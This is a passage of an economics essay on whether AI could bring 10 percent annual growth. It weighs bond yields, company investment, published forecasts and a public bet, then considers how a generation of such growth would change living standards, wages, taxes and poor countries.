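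The link also shows up in data. Some governments sell bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so their yields measure real rates directly. Chow and colleagues find that in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher yields on these bonds tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They caution that these correlations are only suggestive because the periods overlap. But they get similar results from surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries, and from news about valuable patents, which should change growth expectations for reasons unrelated to interest rates.

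The American 30-year inflation-linked bond yielded 2.7 percent in May 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter. This is far below the rate that Ramsey's rule gives for 10 percent growth, so investors as a group are not confidently expecting decades of double-digit growth. But it doesn't show that they rule it out. Suppose they give a 20 percent chance to 30 years of 10 percent growth, and otherwise expect 2 percent. In the boom they would end up 17 times as rich as today instead of 1.8 times, so with a θ of 1 a dollar from the bond would be worth about a tenth as much to them. A 20 percent chance of losing nine-tenths of the bond's value lowers its price by 18 percent. Spread over 30 years, that adds only 0.7 points to the yield:

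| Chance of 30 years of 10% growth | Rise in the 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 points |
| 20% | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 2 points |
| 100% | 8 points |

Changes this small have many other possible causes. The ordinary ten-year Treasury yield rose by about one point in the year to October 2026, and Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, notes that most observers attribute the bulk of this to AI spending. By the same calculation, a 20 percent chance of a decade of 10 percent growth would raise ten-year real yields by about 1.1 points, which is close to the observed rise. But Baker suspects that investors instead expect the Federal Reserve to keep short-term rates higher. Inflation may also have contributed, since an ordinary bond's yield includes expected inflation and consumer prices were 3.8 percent higher in October than a year earlier. The observers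 who attribute the rise to AI mostly mean that data centres are competing for funds, which would raise rates whether or not growth followed.

Real interest rates could also rise because people expect AI to cause human extinction rather than a boom. Chow and colleagues point out that people who expect extinction have no reason to save either. Share prices are even harder to interpret, because faster growth raises future profits but also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them.

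### What companies' investment implies

Wachter and Wachter instead estimate how much more productive the AI sector must become to justify the spending on data centres. They assume a company buys equipment only if it expects the equipment to pay for itself. AI servers last about four years, so investment of $155 billion a year, as in 2022, would maintain a stock worth about $620 billion. Between 2024 and 2027 the five companies will have spent about $2.45 trillion. That is enough to replace worn-out equipment and raise the stock to 2.7 times its old size. In their model the best size for the stock is proportional to productivity, so the spending pays off only if the AI sector has become about 2.7 times as productive.

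The AI sector produced only about 3 percent of American output before the boom, so this jump alone would raise GDP by about 5 percent by 2030. They then suppose that the sector has a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030:

| Further jumps | Chance | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
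| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

An extra 58 percent over seven years is 6.8 percent a year on top of growth from the rest of the economy. That would bring total growth close to 10 percent.

But the investment data support only the first row. Wachter and Wachter didn't infer the 50 percent chances from company spending. They chose them to represent maximum uncertainty after looking at forecasts of AI progress. The first row also depends on managers being right. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the boom could be a bubble, like the laying of fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s, or a race in which each company builds as if it will win most of the market.

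One estimate based on share prices puts long-run growth at about 7 percent a year, which looks too high. It adds a 5 percent premium for the risk of owning shares to the 2.7 percent bond yield, which gives a required return of roughly 8 percent. Dividends supply about 1 percent, so investors must expect the other 7 from growth. But this leaves out the cash companies return by buying back their own shares, and counting it would lower the implied growth rate.

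The more useful result is that the interest rate on a safe bond rises by only about half a percentage point, even with this much growth ahead. The booms are uncertain, so cautious people still save in case none comes. Low real rates are therefore weak evidence against a boom that investors consider possible but far from certain.

### The forecasts side by side

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual economic growth differ by a factor of several hundred. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists 14, ranging from 0.07 percentage points (Acemoglu) to 30 (the *GATE* model). Twelve are below 3 points, and the other two are 18 and 30. The median is about 0.7 points, using the midpoint of each forecast's range.

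The gap comes more from the models' assumptions than from disagreement about data. Most of the low forecasts, like Acemoglu's, cover a limited set of tasks, while in the two high ones machines can take over most or all work. *GATE*'s lead author, Ege Erdil, has said he doesn't expect American growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, falls between the two groups. It simulates the years 2025 to 2045 many times with different assumptions. In one set of simulations AI only assists people, and in the other AI agents can replace workers and researchers. With agents, annual growth is 3.8 percentage points higher on average and typically reaches 4 to 6 percent. A steady 3.8 points would make the economy about twice as large after 20 years, but the average simulation has it more than three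 times as large because a few runs end in enormous booms. The median difference of 2.6 points therefore better describes the typical run. The result depends most on how much computing power each agent needs and how much the economy invests in computing.

| Forecaster | Made in | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, former OpenAI researcher | 2024 | after superhuman AI | 30% or more |
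| Elon Musk | May 2026 | next 5 or 6 years | 12 to 15% (economy doubles) |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | by 2026 | open-ended | 10 to 15% |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | 2025 | after human-level AI | about 5% |
| Sytsma, AI agents | 2025 | 2025 to 2045 | 4 to 6% |
| Survey of US adults | 2026 | 2030 | just over 5% |
| Moll and Imas | 2026 | next 10 to 15 years | 4 to 5% |
| Elon Musk | September 2026 | 2027 | about 4% |
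| Median of Cunningham's list | 2023 to 2025 | mostly the next decade | 0.7 points above normal |

Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's forecasts describe what very capable AI would do, so their figures depend on when it arrives. Wachter and Wachter translate Amodei's idea of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" into 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year. That would add $52 trillion to yearly output, more than the whole American economy produces now, and would take about one more jump than their most extreme scenario includes. Musk and Amodei run companies that sell AI, which gives them a reason to expect a lot from it, or to say they do.

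The survey figure comes partly from a model. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults when AI will be able to do each of eight mental tasks, how widely people will use it, how much it will raise productivity, whether it will replace workers or assist them, and how long displaced workers will need to find new jobs. The researchers put the median answers into their own model and estimated that GDP would be about 8 percent higher by 2030 than without AI, close to their "substantial" scenario. Respondents didn't have to forecast growth themselves, and someone who expects AI to do a lot of office work may never have thought about what that implies for GDP.

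Economists seem to expect less growth from AI than developers do, but a survey's answer choices can affect its results. In a 2023 panel of European economists that Chow and colleagues cite, 64 percent said AI would raise world growth to between 4 and 6 percent over the next decade, and the rest expected no change. Many who chose that range commented that they expected a smaller increase.

### Forecasts already due

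Few of these forecasts have reached their dates, but in the ones that can be checked, people tended to underestimate investment in AI and overestimate how soon it would change the economy. In 2023 Goldman Sachs thought American investment in AI might approach 1 percent of GDP by 2030, according to Cunningham. In 2025, worldwide spending by the five largest companies alone exceeded 1 percent of American GDP.

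Predictions of fast growth have done worse. In December 2025 Musk said that double-digit growth would come within 12 to 18 months. Twelve months later, annual growth is just over 2 percent, and a surge by mid-2027 looks very unlikely. He now expects AI to raise American growth from about 2 percent to about 4 percent in 2027, "maybe even more", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026). The third quarter's 4.3 percent growth doesn't confirm this, since the forecast is for a full year that hasn't begun. The new forecast is also hard to reconcile with his prediction in May that the economy would double. If it grew by 4 percent in 2027, it would then have to grow by about 16 to 20 percent a year to double on his schedule.

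Amodei wrote in 2024 that his "country of geniuses" could exist as early as 2026, and has since moved the date to roughly 2028. Most forecasts of AI's abilities have instead moved earlier. Wachter and Wachter report that the median date for artificial general intelligence on the forecasting site Metaculus went from about 2060 to about 2028 in four years. So far, cautious forecasts of AI's abilities have been too pessimistic, but faster economic growth has not immediately followed the gains in ability.

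### A bet on 15 percent growth

In August 2026 five people bet money on this question, under terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The fast-growth side wins if American real GDP per head, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, is at least 15 percent above its highest level in any quarter up to a year earlier. Comparing with the earlier peak means that a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count. The population figure includes only humans, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.

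| Fast-growth side | Stake | Other side | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill, philosopher | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll, economist | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

The fast-growth side risks $60,000 to win $240,000. At these odds of 4 to 1, it breaks even on average if it has a 20 percent chance of winning. MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen presumably think the chance is higher, and Moll and Ho that it is lower. *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, treats both sides as sincere but favors Moll's.

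The break-even chance implied by the odds is also slightly too low. The stakes rise with inflation, but a dollar is worth less to people who have become much richer, and the fast-growth side gets paid only if the economy has boomed. If incomes were 50 percent higher by then and θ were 1, the break-even chance would be 27 percent. MacAskill also can't profit from his part of the bet. If he wins, Moll will give the $40,000 to a charity working on the dangers of AI.

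The bet's threshold of 15 percent growth in a single year is high. Judging by annual figures, American output per head has risen this fast only in the war years of 1941 to 1943. The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues would just reach the threshold in 2030. Steady growth of 10 percent a year would never reach it, so the economy could double between 2026 and 2033 and the fast-growth side would still lose. That side would win if growth reached 15 percent in just one year, even if it then fell back to 2 percent.

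## What a generation of 10 percent growth would do to living standards

After 25 years of steady 10 percent annual growth, Americans would on average be almost four times as rich as the residents of Monaco are now. That growth rate would still be too slow for MacAskill to win his bet.

### Income per head after a generation

If GDP per head grew by 10 percent a year, it would reach 10.8 times today's level after 25 years and 17.4 times after 30. At 2 percent growth, it would reach only 1.6 and 1.8 times today's level. But no economy is likely to jump from 2 to 10 percent growth in a single year. If growth rose evenly from 2 to 10 percent over ten years and then stayed there for 15, GDP per head would end up nearly eight times today's level, more than a quarter lower than if growth had been 10 percent from the start.

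| GDP per head | Today | 25 years at 2% | 25 years with a gradual start | 25 years at 10% | 30 years at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $95,000 | $156,000 | $738,000 | $1,032,000 | $1,661,000 |
| Brazil | $24,600 | $40,300 | $191,000 | $266,000 | $429,000 |
| Ethiopia | $5,000 | $8,200 | $38,700 | $54,100 | $87,200 |

The starting figures are IMF estimates for 2026, adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries. This adjustment puts average world income at about 27 percent of America's, rather than the one-sixth that Davidson uses. At 10 percent growth, Brazil would reach today's American level in 14 years and Ethiopia in 31. At 2 percent, Brazil would take 68 years and Ethiopia 149.

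These figures assume that output per head grows by 10 percent a year. If total output grew by 10 percent a year instead, and the population by 0.5 percent, output per head would rise 9.6-fold in 25 years. If the population grew by 2.5 percent a year, as it does in some African countries, output per head would rise only 5.8-fold.

### China after 1978 and South Korea after 1960

Two large countries, China and South Korea, have come close to this. China's output per head rose 7.4-fold in the 25 years after 1978 and 12.5-fold in 30 years, according to the World Bank's *Constant GDP per capita for China*. Both figures nearly match the gradual start above. South Korea grew a little more slowly, according to the World Bank's *Constant GDP per capita for the Republic of Korea*.

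| | Start | After 25 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China, from 1978** | | | |
| GDP per head (2010 dollars) | $386 | $2,857 | $4,811 |
| Life expectancy | 63.1 | 73.4 | 74.8 |
| **South Korea, from 1960** | | | |
| GDP per head (2010 dollars) | $1,038 | $6,106 | $9,673 |
| Life expectancy | 53.8 | 68.8 | 71.6 |

Growth explains only part of the rise in life expectancy. In the World Bank's *Life Expectancy at Birth, Total for China*, life expectancy rises by 11 years between 1963 and 1978, when the country was still very poor, and by 10 years over the next 25 years. Basic public health can evidently lengthen lives a lot even when incomes are low. The World Bank's *Life Expectancy at Birth, Total for the Republic of Korea* jumps by more than five years in 1967 alone, which looks more like a change in the data than in people's health.

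Housing improved more steadily. In 1978, city dwellers in China each had 6.7 square metres of living space, about the size of a small bedroom. By 2003 they had 23.7, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Floor Space of Newly Built Residential Buildings and Housing Conditions*. In the countryside, space per person rose from 8.1 to 27.2 square metres. By 2020 the national average was 41.7 (Lin 2022, *Chinese Have More Elbow Room at Home Than a Decade Ago*).

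People also ate better. The FAO, the UN's food agency, finds that the average diet in East Asia rose from 1,600 to 2,900 calories a day between 1961 and 2003, while GDP per head rose tenfold. People in China ate mainly grain until 1978, then began to eat much more meat and other animal products, according to Wang, Zhou and Cox. These foods cost more, so food remained a large part of family budgets for years. Urban incomes rose 2.6-fold after inflation between 1978 and 1993, but food's share of spending fell only from 57.5 to 50.3 percent (National Bureau of Statistics of China, *Per Capita Annual Income and Engel's Coefficient of Urban and Rural Households*). Families have since shifted their spending towards cars and household appliances, according to China's State Council (2025).

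Education spread quickly. About two-thirds of Chinese adults could read in 1982 and about nine-tenths in 2000. Average schooling among Korean adults rose from about four years in 1960 to about nine in 1990. Leisure came much later. China cut its standard working week from 48 to 40 hours only in the mid-1990s, and many people kept working longer. Korean factory workers still averaged about 54 hours a week in the mid-1980s, after 25 years of fast growth.

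Chinese household incomes rose more slowly than GDP. Between 1978 and 2003, real income per person rose 5.1-fold in cities and 5.5-fold in the countryside, according to the table *Per Capita Income of Urban and Rural Households*, while GDP per head rose 7.4-fold. Migration accounts for most of this gap. City dwellers earned much more than villagers, and their share of the population grew from about 18 to 40 percent. Weighting the two groups by their populations in each year gives a rise in average household income of about 6.7-fold.

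### Richer than any country today

China and South Korea could copy richer countries' consumption as well as their factories. A Chinese family in 1980 could see that it lacked things like a refrigerator or a private bathroom, which foreign companies had already designed. Hospitals could buy medicines that other countries had spent decades developing. After about 11 years of 10 percent growth, the United States would pass Monaco, by most counts the richest place in the world, and would then have no richer country to imitate.

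China's output per head is a third of America's, yet its life expectancy of 78 is only about a year shorter than America's. South Koreans live to almost 84 on average, with about three-quarters of American output per head. Higher income evidently adds little to life expectancy once a country has clean water, vaccines and good hospitals. A tenfold rise in American income would therefore lengthen lives mainly by paying for new treatments, which researchers would first have to discover. If AI could help them do so, people might spend much of their new income on health, since they rarely stop wanting to be healthier.

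Extra income also matters less to people who already have a lot. If θ, the measure of this effect in Ramsey's rule for saving, is 1.5, multiplying everyone's income by 10.8 would improve an average Ethiopian's life more than four times as much as an average American's. Economists chose such values to describe how people save, so they are only a rough guide to happiness. But they suggest that the same growth rate would improve lives much less in a rich country than it did in China.

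Today's rich Americans are an imperfect guide to life on a million dollars a year. A family can employ a cook and a nanny because it earns several times as much as they do. If everybody's income rose tenfold, the cook and the nanny would want ten times as much too, so they would be no more affordable than they are now.

### What would become plentiful and what would stay scarce

Robots could supply most physical goods in much larger amounts, provided that the energy supply grew several-fold as well. AI could do the same for advice, tutoring and entertainment. But for almost every kind of good, there is a version that machines can't multiply:

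| | Could become plentiful | Would stay scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | Floor space, repairs, heating and cooling | A house by a quiet lake near a big city |
| Travel | Vehicles, fuel and hotel rooms | Uncrowded beaches and famous sights |
| Education | Private lessons from AI, school buildings | Places at the most admired university |
| Care | Medicines, scans, help with lifting and washing | The company of another person |
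| Clothing | Well-made clothes in any size | A label that shows its owner is richer than others |

Prime land stays scarce because its value depends on where it is. If a lake has room for 1,000 houses and everybody becomes ten times as rich, the price of those houses rises roughly tenfold and the same sort of people buy them as before. Robots could help by building fast railways to less crowded lakes, or pleasant new cities, but they couldn't put everyone close to the centre of Paris.

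Status is even scarcer, because one person can rise in a ranking only if somebody else falls. A car that once impressed the neighbours stops impressing them when everyone can afford it. Some of the growth would therefore go into competition that leaves people no better off on average.

The number of people limits the supply of human attention, but that supply could grow if machines took over other work. If half of America's 160 million workers became teachers, the country would have more than one teacher for every schoolchild. But there would never be enough people for everyone to have a full-time human assistant. Trammell and Korinek cite the suggestion that people would keep paying other people for childcare, sport, the arts and religious services. They also point out that after engines replaced horses and sailboats, spending on them shrank as a share of the economy but never came close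 to disappearing.

Real GDP already accounts for such scarcity, because statisticians weight each good by what people spend on it. Suppose a quarter of spending always goes to things whose quantity can't grow. For GDP per head to rise 10.8-fold, the supply of everything else would have to rise 24-fold. A typical family would have far more manufactured goods, but about the same access as now to good locations and other people's time. If cost disease raised the share spent on scarce things above a quarter, a 24-fold rise would not be enough.

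### What GDP would miss

GDP measures production, so it can rise by much more or much less than people's well-being. Free smartphone maps, for example, help their users without adding much to GDP (Brynjolfsson 2025). GDP can also miss most of the benefit of a new good. If a new pill costs $100 and cures a disease that a patient would have paid $50,000 to be rid of, the sale adds only $100 to GDP. If the pill also replaces a treatment that cost $20,000, measured GDP can even fall, unless statisticians count the pill as a cheaper version of the old treatment.

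The gains that GDP doesn't count could be large in an AI boom, because copying software costs almost nothing. According to Gulf Times' *AI will not supercharge GDP growth*, smartphones had thousands of times the processing power of the biggest 1960s computers by 2017, yet the telecoms industry's share of GDP had hardly changed. The article predicts that AI will similarly bring people large benefits almost for free, but that some uses will bring no benefit, for example when competing companies all use AI to improve their marketing and cancel out each other's efforts.

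Collis tried to measure the free benefits by offering people different amounts of money to give up generative AI for a month. On average they valued it at $98 a month, though about half would have given it up for $3 and 12 percent would have refused $400. That average adds up to $97 billion a year for 82 million American users in 2024, while AI companies earned only about $7 billion from American users that year. But $97 billion was only about a third of 1 percent of American GDP, so by this measure free AI services had not yet changed living standards much.

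Small errors in measuring growth would add up over a generation. If GDP per head officially grew by 10 percent a year but statistics missed another percentage point of improvement each year, people would be 13.6 times as well off after 25 years, not 10.8 times as the official figures would show. Moll and Imas also think GDP may miss some of the gains from AI. In the Jamaica Gleaner (2025), the economist Diane Coyle calls GDP at best a lagging indicator. Steam power and electricity took decades to show up in official statistics, and even then the measured gains in income were surprisingly modest. Living standards could therefore improve greatly even if official growth never reached 10 percent a year.

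### Growth that households don't consume

GDP can also rise much faster than consumption, because it includes investment in factories, data centres and power lines. If an economy now consumes 80 percent of its output and fast growth requires it to invest half, 25 years of 10 percent growth would raise output to 10.8 times today's level but consumption to only 6.8 times.

Consumption could fall at first. If it dropped suddenly from 80 to 50 percent of output, people would consume 37.5 percent less. At 10 percent growth, consumption would take about five years to regain its old level, and just over six to catch up with where 2 percent growth would have taken it. A gradual change could avoid the initial drop, and the extra growth would soon make up for the smaller share of output consumed.

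Chinese households received a fairly small share of the country's output even before its boom. In 1978, GDP per head was 385 yuan but average household income was only 171 yuan, according to Xinhua's *China Yearbook 2024* (2026). The rest went mostly to the government and state-owned companies, which invested much of it.

Some investment only replaces equipment that has worn out, so it doesn't make the economy larger. With a capital-output ratio of 3 and depreciation of 5 percent a year, replacement takes 15 percent of output. If depreciation rose to 10 percent because chips and robots became obsolete quickly, replacement would take 30 percent. GDP counts all of that spending, so consumption per head would be a better guide than GDP to living standards during an AI boom.

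### Who would receive the income

An average of a million dollars per person would mean little to someone who had lost their job and owned nothing. China's boom benefited many people because it needed hundreds of millions of workers. But the gap between city and countryside still grew, with average urban income 2.6 times rural income in 1978 and 3.2 times in 2003. Before the reforms, income differences in China were much smaller than in most other countries, according to Country Studies' *Income Distribution*. They began to widen in the 1980s as the reforms created new ways to earn money. An automated economy might need few workers, so its owners could grow rich without paying much in wages.

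How much of the gain workers would receive depends on labour's share of income, now about 60 percent, which the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues lowers to 45 percent by 2030. If GDP per head rose 10.8-fold in 25 years, an average person living entirely on wages would end up with:

| Labour's share after 25 years | Wage income compared with today | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10.8 times | 10% |
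| 40% | 7.2 times | 8.2% |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 5.3% |
| 5% | 0.9 times | −0.4% |

Workers would still be better off than under 2 percent growth with today's labor share unless that share fell below about 9 percent. But the table's figures are averages, so they would be the same if half the workforce lost their jobs and the other half earned twice as much. They also use average prices, so a city tenant whose rent rose with the price of prime land would gain less than the table shows.

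Trammell and Korinek find that full automation could raise or lower wages. They compare humanoid robots with immigrants. If immigrants have the same skills as existing workers, wages eventually return to their old level, once investors have supplied enough equipment for the larger workforce. If their skills differ, the two groups complement each other, and existing workers earn more in total, although some of them lose.

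Robots can also reduce wages by competing with workers for equipment. As robots improve, investors put more money into them and less into tools for people, so workers produce less. In Trammell and Korinek's model, with capital's exponent at one third, wages rise only if human work improves more than half as fast as robots do. If robots became 10 percent more efficient each year, human work would have to improve by more than 5 percent a year for wages to rise. That is more than twice as fast as American output per hour has typically grown.

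Households that own shares or have money in pension funds would receive part of the profits, but many have neither. Governments could support those households at a low tax rate. After 25 years of 10 percent growth, a tenth of American output, divided equally, would give every person about $103,000 a year, more than current output per person. Rich countries already collect about a third of GDP in taxes.

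The difficulty would be raising the money from new sources. Income taxes and payroll contributions now supply about half of rich countries' tax revenue, and most of that comes from wages. If wages shrank as a share of income, governments would have to tax profits, land or consumption instead. Companies can move profits and patents abroad, as Ireland's accounts show, but they can't move land, so a tax on prime land could raise a lot if its price rose with incomes. However, owners of capital might have more political influence than they do today, and workers would have less if they could no longer threaten to strike. The economy would be rich enough for ordinary people to share in the boom, so whether they did would depend on politics.

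### Whether poor countries would share in it

Fast growth in rich countries would not automatically reach poor ones. The average American now produces 19 times as much as the average Ethiopian. If the United States grew by 10 percent a year for 25 years and Ethiopia by 2 percent, the ratio would rise to 126. If both grew by 10 percent, the ratio would stay at 19, but Ethiopia would be as rich as Portugal is today.

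Cheap robots would let poor countries build roads, homes and hospitals without first training millions of specialists. They could also stop poor countries from catching up as China and South Korea did, by exporting goods made by low-paid workers. A company that can run a factory with robots has less reason to open it where wages are low. Poor countries with sunny land or valuable minerals would have something else to sell, but those without either might need foreign investment or aid to buy their first machines.

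Living standards would also depend on who owned the robots. If foreign companies owned the robots in Ethiopia, the output would count in Ethiopia's GDP, but the profits would go abroad. Guyana has had a few years of enormous growth from oil that foreign companies produce, and the IMF puts its output per head at $99,000 in 2026, higher than America's. Its people still don't have an American standard of living. They live to only about 70, eight years less than people in China, which has a third as much output per head. Their health may improve as the government spends the oil money.

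Foreign aid could do far more than it does now. After 25 years of 10 percent growth, 1 percent of American output would be about $3.5 trillion a year. Divided among the roughly 800 million people who now live in extreme poverty, it would give each of them more than $4,000 a year, about four times the extreme poverty line. In 2024 rich donor countries gave about a third of 1 percent of their national income in aid. Even if that share stayed the same, the amount would grow almost elevenfold along with their economies.
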